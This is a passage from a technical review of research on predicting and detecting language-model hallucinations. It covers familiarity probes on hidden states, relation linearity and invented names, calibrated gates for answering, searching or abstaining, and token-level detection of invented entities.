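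| Dataset | Linear probe | Attention probe | Attention probe, soft target | Soft target, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.56 to 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.69 to 0.86 | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| Natural Questions | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.63 to 0.79 | 0.66 to 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | 0.57 to 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.75 |

Reading the prompt worked nearly as well as reading the answer on Natural Questions but clearly worse on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts. The linear probe is a weak baseline because it averages all positions equally in the last layer. On HotpotQA, two of the five models have exactly the same AUROC with and without soft targets. That would be surprising for separate training runs, so the benefit of soft targets on that dataset is uncertain.

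More importantly, the prompts in all three datasets include the passage that contains the answer, so the probes predict whether a model will misread text in its prompt. Failing to recall a fact about a footballer is a different kind of error, and these results may not apply to it.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tested recall more directly with TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, alongside school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). They inserted a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trained them together with a linear probe, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Because the inserted vectors change what the model computes, a good score shows only that the model can estimate its errors with some help, not that it does so when it reads an ordinary question.

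On TriviaQA, ordinary linear probes that read a position near the end of the answer had AUROCs of about 0.76 in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. With inserted vectors, AUROCs rose to between 0.79 and 0.87. When Mrykhin and Malykh took the reading before the answer instead, the method with inserted vectors still beat the linear probe that had access to the answer in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

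### Transfer to new datasets

Probes for wrong answers generalise much less well than probes for familiarity. When Brzezinka moved familiarity probes between athletes, cities, writers and musicians, they kept an average AUROC of at least 0.92. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for wrong answers in Gemma 3 12B on two of their three datasets and tested them on the third. The linear probes scored between 0.51 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing. The probes with inserted vectors scored 0.63 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 on MedQA and 0.52 on GSM8K.

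Those datasets differ widely, since arithmetic errors have little in common with wrong answers about a person's birthplace. Transfer between similar tasks is better. Ji and colleagues trained their estimator on some question-answering datasets and got 73 per cent accuracy on unseen ones, and 79 per cent on a separate collection of annotated hallucinations. Accuracy fell to 65 per cent when they trained on question answering and tested on translation, and to 37.5 per cent in the opposite direction. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for each model and dataset and did not test transfer.

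A possible reason is that models represent different kinds of correctness along different directions. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions with candidate answers. They computed each direction as the average difference between the vectors for right and wrong answers at the last token of the answer. The directions for science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions were nearly perpendicular in most of the models, with cosine similarities of at most 0.31 in all five. Using a direction from science questions to choose answers worked better than using the model's own probabilities for history questions, but worse for sentence completion.

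Such a signal can stop working when the format changes. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question, then used the science direction to choose among them. Accuracy was 35.3 per cent, slightly below the 36.0 per cent for the model's most likely answer. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7 per cent.

None of these studies tests whether a probe trained on errors about one kind of entity predicts errors about another kind when the form of the question stays the same. Such a test would be the counterpart to the transfer tests for familiarity. If the probe transferred well, that would suggest that the failures above come mostly from differences between tasks.

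### Hard questions and private knowledge

A probe that predicts a model's errors may only be detecting which questions are hard for any language model, such as the birthplace of a lower-league footballer. If so, a probe trained on another model's activations should predict those errors about as well.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The classifiers used hidden states computed from the question alone, taken either from that model or from other models. On standard evaluations, the model's own states gave no advantage. They suggest that models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, which would hide any private knowledge a model has about its own correctness.

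Ji and colleagues found a small advantage in using a model's own states to predict its hallucinations. In question answering, Mistral 7B's states predicted Llama 2's hallucinations with 81.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.6 per cent for Llama 2's own. For translation, the figures were 73.1 and 76.9 per cent. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the largest model they tried was usually the best detector, whichever model had written the answers. A larger model has presumably learned more about which questions are difficult.

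Kazei reached a similar conclusion by comparing the activations of small models with simple features of the question, including a coarse difficulty category. The share of correct answers ranged from 19.5 to 62.2 per cent across the three categories, so the category alone was a strong predictor. Using the vector at the final prompt token raised prediction accuracy by 2.4 percentage points across all questions but lowered it by 2.5 points for questions about obscure subjects. Both changes are within the variation between test folds.

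Kazei offers a reason to expect this. The model's activations must contain the information that determines whether it refuses, but they need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world. This argument is correct but incomplete. A failed lookup at the name makes an error more likely, and a probe may detect the failed lookup even if nothing in the model represents the error itself.

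### What hidden states add to the model's own outputs

Reading activations requires access to a model's internals, so it is worth doing only if it provides information about errors that the outputs don't. The probability that a model assigns to its own words already helps predict errors. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) controlled for output confidence in 14 models and found that this removed an average of 60.3 per cent of the signal from activation probes. The rest could not be recovered from the outputs, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training.

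*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds hidden states to a predictor that already combines several output signals, and measures the gain after the model has written a response.

| Task | Gain in AUROC, Qwen | Gain in AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an identifier in the response exists | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.029 | 0.060 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, but only the largest is clearly above 0.02. The first task resembles separating real names from invented ones. Hidden states did well on it alone, but adding them to the other signals improved the score very little because it was already close to the maximum. In Qwen, using only which identifier the response contained gave an AUROC of 0.983.

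Armstrong and colleagues report a larger advantage, on 1,999 pairs of science questions and supplied answers. Their direction separated right from wrong answers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer. A weaker baseline probably explains much of the larger advantage, because it was a single output measure with no training on the task, while the direction came from 50 labelled questions. Their test also needs an answer to score, so it cannot predict an error before the model writes an answer.

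Before the model answers, the main output available is its distribution over the first token of the answer. The graded study uses the entropy of that distribution as a baseline. Entropy predicted errors about real entities with an AUROC of 0.66 in Bielik 11B, 0.63 in PLLuM 12B and 0.44 in Qwen3 14B. The familiarity probe at the same position reached 0.76, 0.72 and 0.91. Entropy probably predicts errors poorly because an answer to "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" tends to begin with his name, whatever the model then claims about him.

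## Errors about familiar names, and the effect of the relation asked

A familiarity signal predicts errors mainly because models get most facts about obscure people wrong. It helps much less with errors about well-known people and their work, such as the paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly attributed to Andrej Karpathy. These errors may make up a growing share of the total as models learn more names. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave the names of 995 widely viewed public figures to three current commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models recognised 93 to 99 per cent of them, so a signal that only separates recognised from unrecognised names would treat nearly all of these people alike.

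### Two questions about one name

The prompts "Yehudi Menuhin played the" and "Yehudi Menuhin was the son of" produce the same vector at the last token of "Menuhin", so a familiarity score read there is also the same. A model will very probably complete the first prompt correctly with "violin", but the second is harder. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model named the father as "Salomon Menuhin", when he was Moshe Menuhin. A high familiarity score would miss the error about the father, and a low one would flag the correct answer "violin". Adding invented violinists to a test would raise the score's AUROC without solving this problem.

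A probe at the final entity token can draw on the relation only if the question states it before the name. In "What instrument does Yehudi Menuhin play?" the word "instrument" comes first, so the vector at the name can reflect it. In "Who is Yehudi Menuhin's father?" the word "father" comes after the name, so the vector cannot reflect it.

Models recall some facts about well-known entities much more reliably than others. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked many models about universities, museums, bridges and similar entities. The table shows the average rate of correct answers, grouped by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover the entity.

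| Wikipedia editions | Questions asking for a name | Questions asking for a founding year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 6 to 15 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 16 or more | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The gap is widest for the most prominent entities, which would have the highest familiarity scores, although that group is small (39). Li's explanation is that every mention of a famous bridge repeats its name, while few give its opening year. Models can also always produce a plausible year, and they gave wrong answers to 37 to 47 per cent of the questions about years, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about capitals.

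### Wrong answers that draw on stored associations

Even a signal that had access to the question might miss some errors about familiar names, because the model may produce them in much the same way as correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* divides hallucinations by whether they depend on what the model has learned about the subject. In an associated hallucination, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together, although he was born in Honolulu. The hallucination is unassociated if the model gives Portland as the birthplace of a Brenda Johnston it knows nothing about.

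The researchers built 12,293 prompts from Wikidata about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and gave them to the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the name and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$:

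$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

If blocking the name changes nothing, the divergence is 0. If there were only two possible answers and their probabilities went from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence would be about 0.10, using natural logarithms. The researchers called a wrong answer associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. For Llama, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

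By this count, 16 per cent of Llama's errors were associated. This is probably a low estimate, because the threshold is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it. The unassociated group therefore includes errors that depend on the name as much as some correct answers do.

Inside Llama, the associated errors look much like correct answers. The vectors at the name's tokens are about as long for both, while those for unassociated errors are about 5 per cent shorter in the middle layers. At the final prompt token, vectors within each group start out with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to one another. By layer 25 it drops to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors. This is probably because little information about the particular person reaches the end of the prompt in the unassociated cases, so the vectors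 mostly reflect the wording that all the prompts share.

The researchers then trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors v. correct answers | Unassociated errors v. correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the final entity token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the final prompt token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
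| Vector at the final prompt token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The prompts had the form "The name of the father of [subject] is", so the model had already processed the relation when it reached the name. The low score of 0.65 is therefore not simply the result of measuring the signal too early.

Even an AUROC of 0.65 may overstate how well the probe detects errors. Every associated error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. If about half of the correct answers fall below that average, a detector that measured only dependence on the name would rank every associated error above that half. If it did roughly no better than chance against the other half, its AUROC would be about 0.75. The probes could therefore have reached 0.65 or 0.69 without any information about whether the answer was true.

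The high scores for unassociated errors also need care. Page views alone reached 0.87, so much of the probe's 0.91 could come from telling obscure people from famous ones. Among people in the lowest third of the popularity scale, 94 per cent of Llama's answers were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, 52 per cent were correct, 14 per cent were associated errors and 34 per cent were unassociated errors. Most errors were therefore unassociated even for the best-known people, and the detection test doesn't measure how well a probe would catch those errors.

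Sampling several answers has the same weakness as reading activations. In Llama, a consistency score over five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated errors but only 0.62 for associated ones.

Llama itself also had trouble learning to tell associated errors from correct answers. After the researchers fine-tuned it to decline when its answer would be an unassociated error, it declined on 82 per cent of new cases of that kind. It declined on only 28 per cent of associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 per cent for questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate on them to only 33 per cent.

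*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from controlled experiments with spurious correlations. The resulting hallucinations were often confident, and probes of internal states detected them poorly. Neither larger models nor refusal training solved the problem.

A low familiarity signal is a reasonable warning that the model has nothing to recall. A high signal shows that the model has stored something about the person, but that information could lead to a plausible wrong answer as easily as to the right one. This fits the weak results for predicting errors among known athletes in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*.

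### Linear relations and invented names

The relation also affects what a model does with a name it has never encountered. Lu and colleagues connect this to linearity, which Merullo and colleagues studied by approximating the step from a subject to a fact as $o \approx Ws + b$. A relation is linear to the extent that one matrix $W$ and one vector $b$ work for all its subjects. The relation between a landmark and its country is close to linear, but the relation between a person and their father is not, because hardly any general rule leads from a person to the name of a parent.

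Lu and colleagues measured linearity with real facts. They gave each model a question followed by its correct answer, and averaged the vectors over all the tokens of the name in a middle layer to get $s$. Averaging over the answer's tokens in a late layer gave $o$. They estimated $W$ and $b$ from three quarters of the facts for a relation, with a penalty on large weights, and tested them on the rest:

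$$\Delta\cos = \underset{j}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[\cos(W s_j + b,\; o_j) - \cos(s_j,\; o_j)\right]$$

If the name's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the answer's vector, and the map raised the similarity to 0.8, the improvement would be 0.7. The scores include 0.94 for a landmark's country, 0.92 for a star's constellation, 0.69 for a person's father and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

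A stricter measure than the cosine is how often the linear map produces the same next token as the full model. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OLMo 3 7B this happens 87.5 per cent of the time for countries' capitals and 7.5 per cent for fathers. A map can probably improve the cosine a good deal by pointing towards people's names in general, without finding the right one, which may explain why fathers still score 0.69.

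For the main test, Lu and colleagues invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, 3,000 in all. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only five. They asked four chat models about these subjects and told them to answer with a single short phrase. Since the subjects don't exist, any specific answer counted as a hallucination. One response placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States, and another put the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius.

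| Model | Hallucination rate | Correlation with Δcos across relations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.1% | 0.60 |

In all four models, the more linear a relation was, the more often the model made up an answer. A familiarity score that was equally low for every invented subject would not have predicted this variation.

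Some invented names might look more real than others. To check whether this mattered, Lu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate every name from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as how much it resembled a real name, how made-up it looked and how well it suited a person, company or star. They then computed partial correlations, which measure the association left after controlling for another variable. Across the four models together, the partial correlation between linearity and hallucination was 0.67 to 0.70 when controlling for the ratings, and about 0.68 when controlling for the length of the names or questions. The names' appearance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although Gemini's ratings may not match how the tested models process the names.

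The number of possible answers is a more serious rival explanation. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) classes people's names as hard to guess and professions as easy, because there are relatively few professions and a model can default to the common ones. Lu and colleagues measured the number of possible answers for each relation as $\exp(H)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the correct answers in the real data. Four equally common answers give a value of 4, and the value falls towards 1 if one of them dominates. After they controlled for the logarithm of this number, linearity was no longer a significant predictor ($p$ = 0.088). It remained significant with the five other controls for the range of answers, but 15 relations are too few to separate linearity cleanly from ease of guessing.

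Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the instruction. When Lu and colleagues told the models to answer only if they knew and otherwise to say "I don't know", average hallucination rates fell to between 0 and 3.9 per cent. The relation asked thus affects hallucination when a model tends to guess, and a plain instruction can remove most of that tendency.

### Why a linear relation might invite a guess

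Lu and colleagues propose that a linear relation gives the model an easy way to produce an answer of the right type even when it has stored nothing about the subject. The linear map turns any name's vector into something like a country or a constellation. For a nonlinear relation, the model lacks this shortcut, so it is more likely to detect that it has no answer and decline.

Other work on these maps suggests that, for a relation with few common answers, a model could sometimes make a reasonable guess without using the name at all. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied maps for one relation to the subjects of others and found that they extract broad properties. For example, the maps for the country of a capital and the country of a dish both extract something like "country of X". When Rohweder and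 colleagues removed the part of the formula that depends on the subject, the remaining constant still gave the right sport for 6 of 24 athletes, though it gave no correct capitals.

Mistakes about real subjects also fit the proposal. Lu and colleagues found that wrong answers were more often of the right type when the relation was more linear, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. One model wrongly credited Nike with a camera accessory, but the answer was of the right type because Nike is a company that makes products. The answer "Salomon Menuhin" failed the type test because the judge found no publicly known person of that name.

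All of this evidence is correlational, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has weakened the linear map inside a model and shown that the model then guesses less often about invented landmarks.

For real subjects, the models were more accurate on linear relations, counting only the questions they answered. Asking for a landmark's country may therefore be relatively safe when the landmark is famous and risky when it is invented. An error predictor that adds a penalty for each relation to a familiarity score would need to vary that penalty with familiarity.

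The vector at the name might contain some of the information such a predictor needs. Rohweder and colleagues built an "entity lens" that reads the final entity token in the neutral prompt "[name] is known for" and estimates which words the model is ready to produce about the entity. Although the lens had no information about any relation, it tended to rank the model's answers higher for the more linear relations, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. In a separate test of what the model wrote freely about each entity, the text mentioned an athlete's sport 69 per cent of the time and a person's father only 11 per cent. The name's vector evidently makes some facts more available than others, and a single familiarity score can't capture that difference.

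The lens was much less informative about individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between its rankings and those of the linear map was only 0.24. Some failures came from names that the model seemed to confuse with others. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues attribute to confusion with the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. If they are right, a name can look familiar because the model has partly confused it with someone else's, and a high familiarity score would then accompany facts about the wrong person.

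### Familiarity after controlling for popularity

Familiarity can still help predict errors about real people. In the graded Polish study, Brzezinka used a likelihood-ratio test to compare two regressions. One predicted errors from page views, a measure of popularity, and domain. The other also included the familiarity probe's score, read at the final prompt token. Adding the score improved the prediction in Bielik 11B ($p$ = 0.013) and Qwen3 14B ($p$ < 0.001).

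The Bielik result is more reliable than the Qwen3 result, because Qwen3 got so few entities right. The probe may also have improved the prediction by measuring a model's exposure to a name better than page views do. That would still make the probe useful, but it would not show that the probe detects whether a particular answer is true.

Brzezinka asked one general question about each entity, so the relation never varied and the model could choose which facts to mention. An answer about Menuhin could be correct without naming his father. The study supports using familiarity to estimate which people a model will describe correctly, but it could not test whether the same score separates safe questions about a person from risky ones. That would require comparing results across several different questions about the same entity.

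## Deciding whether to answer, search or abstain

A model can have a strong familiarity signal and still answer nearly every question. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, the four Bielik models gave 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people. The models refused twice, hedged once and otherwise made direct assertions, even though a linear probe could separate the invented athletes from the famous ones almost perfectly.

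The prompts asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-4-12B often refused the same prompts. It refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 fabricated athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones.

In the graded study, Brzezinka counted refusals in 1,600 answers from the largest model of each family, covering athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

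| Model | Refusals, real entities | Refusals, fabricated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |

Gemma-4 refused in 64 per cent of its answers about real writers, 58 per cent for athletes and 52 per cent for musicians, but only 3 per cent for cities. Some of the cities were obscure, and Gemma-4's activations separate famous cities from invented ones well, so it should have refused more of the city questions if it declined whenever a name was unfamiliar. Brzezinka attributes the difference to a policy of caution about biographies.

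Familiarity still seems to affect Gemma-4's refusals. The model refused more often for fabricated entities (62 per cent) than for real ones (44 per cent). Among the famous athletes, those it declined to describe also had lower familiarity scores than those it described (AUROC 0.955), though it declined only seven.

Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

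### Answerability and abstention

An informal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B found a similar gap with questions that have no known answer, such as predictions and hypotheticals. At the final prompt token, a linear probe separated 2,337 answerable questions from 1,032 unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy of 97.4 per cent. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Yet the model declined 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions and 27.4 per cent of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether a question had an answer.

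A second probe, trained to predict when the model would correctly abstain, reached only 74.1 per cent. The unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the first direction than those it declined, although the two groups overlapped heavily.

The probe's high score may partly reflect the style of the questions, since only the answerable ones came from trivia collections. Some of the unanswerable questions are matters of opinion, which a model can reasonably discuss without abstaining. The experiment also didn't change any activations, so it can't show whether the answerability signal affects refusals.

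*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) makes a similar distinction for mathematics, using one probe for whether a problem is solvable and another for whether the model's output says so.

Knowledge refusals can also be separate from refusals of harmful requests. *Two Refusals or One?* finds an average cosine similarity of only 0.049 between the directions for the two in a Llama model. Ablating the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 16 per cent but had no clear effect on knowledge refusals, which went from 82 to 88 per cent. Ablating the knowledge direction had only a weak effect, even though a probe could detect the distinction perfectly. Itai and colleagues, however, found a shared component in Qwen3-4B, so the overlap may depend on the model.

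### How a gate works

If a model doesn't act on its familiarity signal, a separate program can. Such a program is called a gate, and it works in four steps:

1. The model processes the question once, and the gate reads the score. The model has to make this pass before answering anyway, so the reading costs almost nothing.
2. The gate converts the score into the probability of a wrong answer.
3. It compares that probability with a threshold.
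4. The model then answers from memory, searches for information or abstains.

The second step needs labelled examples. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers $a$ and $b$ so that a raw score $s$ becomes a probability:

$$p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

The threshold depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and abstaining scores 0. If $p$ is the probability that an answer from memory is wrong, answering from memory scores $(1 - p) - 4p = 1 - 5p$ on average, which is better than abstaining only if $p$ is below 0.2. If searching lowers the score by 0.1 and leaves a 10 per cent risk of error, it scores $0.9 - 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.4$ on average, so answering from memory is better than searching only if $p$ is below 0.12. With these numbers, the gate should let the model answer from memory when $p$ is below 0.12 and have it search when $p$ is higher,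 abstaining if the search finds nothing.

These calculations work only if $p$ is the probability of the right event. Brzezinka's probe learned to recognise real names, so its output is not the probability of a wrong answer. The usual test is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with what happened:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - e_b \rvert$$

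Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average predicted risk and $e_b$ is the actual share of errors. The raw probe's calibration error was between 0.41 and 0.64. After Platt scaling on wrong answers, it fell to 0.039 for Bielik, 0.049 for PLLuM, 0.063 for Gemma-4 and 0.000 for Qwen3.

The calibration error of zero for Qwen3 means little, because Qwen3 was wrong about 98 per cent of the entities. A gate that predicted a 98 per cent risk of error for every question would get the same result without identifying any questions that were safe to answer.

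The labels that mark answers as wrong can also be unreliable. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote conclusions from sets of premises. Keyword matching counted 15.7 per cent of the conclusions as correct, while stricter judges accepted 5.5 per cent, and changing the labels changed which predictors worked. When predictors had to run before the answer was written and transfer to new data, four simple features, including prompt length and the number of premises, beat every hidden-state probe. A gate for questions about names should likewise have to beat a simple rule based on the entity's popularity or type.

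### Risk and coverage

A stricter threshold makes a gate more reliable but leaves more questions unanswered. A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, one ranks the questions from safest to riskiest by the gate's score and lets the model answer one more at a time. The area under the curve is the average risk:

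$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{wrong answers among the } k \text{ safest}}{k}$$

Take five questions, of which the model would get three right and two wrong. Suppose a gate ranks them right, right, wrong, right, wrong.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong so far | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.25 |
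| 5 | 100% | 2 | 0.40 |

The average of the last column is 0.20. Putting both wrong answers last would give 0.13, putting them first would give 0.71, and a random order would average 0.40. Lower is better, but the best possible value depends on how often the model is wrong, so an area is hard to interpret without the error rate.

Brzezinka compared gates on 320 entities per model, a quarter of them fabricated. The familiarity probe's area averaged 0.797 over the four models. Four detectors that need at least one written answer did better, with lower areas ranging from 0.708 for semantic entropy to 0.773. The table also gives the area for a perfect gate, calculated from the formula and each model's error rate.

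| Model | No gate | Perfect gate | Familiarity probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.841 | 0.55 | 0.701 | 0.697 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.922 | 0.72 | 0.852 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.978 | 0.90 | 0.923 | 0.944 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.600 | 0.23 | 0.712 | 0.381 |

For Bielik, the probe achieved about half the improvement a perfect gate would, and semantic entropy did hardly any better. For Gemma-4, the probe seems worse than no gate.

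The Gemma-4 result again occurs because the judge marked most refusals as correct, so a gate that held back unfamiliar names lost many "correct" answers. A detector that reads the response can benefit from the same mistake by recognising refusals. When Brzezinka looked only at the entities that Gemma-4 answered questions about, the model's error rate was 0.90 and every gate scored between 0.83 and 0.93, so none was very useful.

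Without Gemma-4, the probe's average area is 0.825 and semantic entropy's is 0.817. The other three detectors score between 0.86 and 0.90, so most of the apparent advantage of waiting for an answer disappears. (Brzezinka adapted those three detectors, so the originals might do better.)

The probe's main advantage is that it can be used before the model writes anything, whereas semantic entropy needs five answers. Among the gates that need only the question, the probe had a lower average error rate than the dispersion measures (0.815) and first-token entropy (0.835). But with the probe, Bielik would still be wrong in about 70 per cent of its answers, averaged over all levels of coverage. For names this obscure, choosing when to answer from memory can't make a model reliable, so it needs another source of information.

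### Searching, or asking the user

A familiarity signal often fails to distinguish obscure names from invented ones, but this matters little when deciding whether to search. A search would help with a real village and should find nothing about an invented one, which is a good reason to abstain. However, a system that searches when familiarity is low would rarely search for famous names, so it would miss errors like the one about Yehudi Menuhin's father.

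An unfamiliar name also doesn't guarantee that a search will help, because the search may return poor documents. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) predicts the benefit of searching directly from a model's internal states. In a test with Falcon on TriviaQA, letting the model write even a few tokens substantially improved the predictions, and the first tokens helped most. The method needs the beginnings of two answers, one with retrieved documents and one without, so it still requires a search even though the model doesn't have to write full answers.

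A gate can also make good decisions without improving the final result. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a probe to decide when a model should ask the user for missing information. The probe did nearly as well as a gate given the true labels, but the model's performance on the final task did not improve. For a gate to help, the model must also be able to use the information it gets back.

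### Flagging invented names as the model writes

A familiarity check on the question can't cover names that the model introduces in its answer. For example, a model asked to summarise an area of law may invent a case in its third paragraph. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented entities as the model writes them.

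The probes were trained and tested on long answers about topics such as biology, history and law. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled each name, date and citation in these answers by searching the web. A human annotator agreed with its labels in 84 per cent of 50 cases. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling process caught 80.6 per cent of them but also flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged entities. The labels are therefore noisy, which affects both the probes' training and their test scores.

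The probe reads the vector $h_i$ at every token $i$ of the answer, about 95 per cent of the way up the model, and gives it a risk:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

An entity's score is the highest risk among its tokens, because an error may be confined to one of them, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". A second version of the probe also trains small LoRA weights inside the model. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Recall is the share of invented entities the detector catches when it wrongly flags 10 per cent of the real ones.

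| Detector | AUROC, long answers | Recall, long answers | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

Probes detect hallucination much better than semantic entropy does in long answers, but even the best probe would raise many false alarms. In an answer with 10 invented names and 90 real ones, it would catch about 7 of the invented names and wrongly flag 9 of the real ones.

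Obeso and colleagues also stopped the model and made it abstain whenever a token's risk passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80 per cent and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Abstaining raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the method is not reliable enough for production use.

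These probes are related to the familiarity signal but measure something different, because they read names the model has just written, where the vector also reflects the preceding text. Probes trained on one model also worked well on text from others, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC, so they probably rely largely on how doubtful a claim is regardless of which model wrote it. Many errors wrongly connect two real entities, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited a real paper to Andrej Karpathy. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is poorly suited to these errors, because neither name is invented.

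A more complex probe may not help much. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network on Qwen 2.5 7B. They report that AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.953, but recall at 10 per cent false alarms rose only from 0.689 to 0.702. The AUROC figures match the reported accuracies to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error, so recall is probably the safer comparison.

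*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a much worse result for linear probes of the model that wrote the text, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. A method that did not use hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.83. The probes used four evenly spaced layers, which could understate a signal concentrated at one depth, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on how widely the earlier success applies.

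### Training a model to act on the signal

Developers can train the model to abstain instead of adding a gate. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, trained a model's weights to reproduce the effect of steering. They sampled ten answers to each question and called it known if at least seven were right, and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They then averaged the vectors at the last token of the question for each group, and subtracted the known average from the unknown average to get $v$.

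For an unknown question with vector $a$, the target is $a + \alpha v$, and for a known question it is $a - \alpha v$. They then trained part of a single layer to produce these targets, which pushed the vectors for known and unknown questions further apart. After this training, the model needed no steering.

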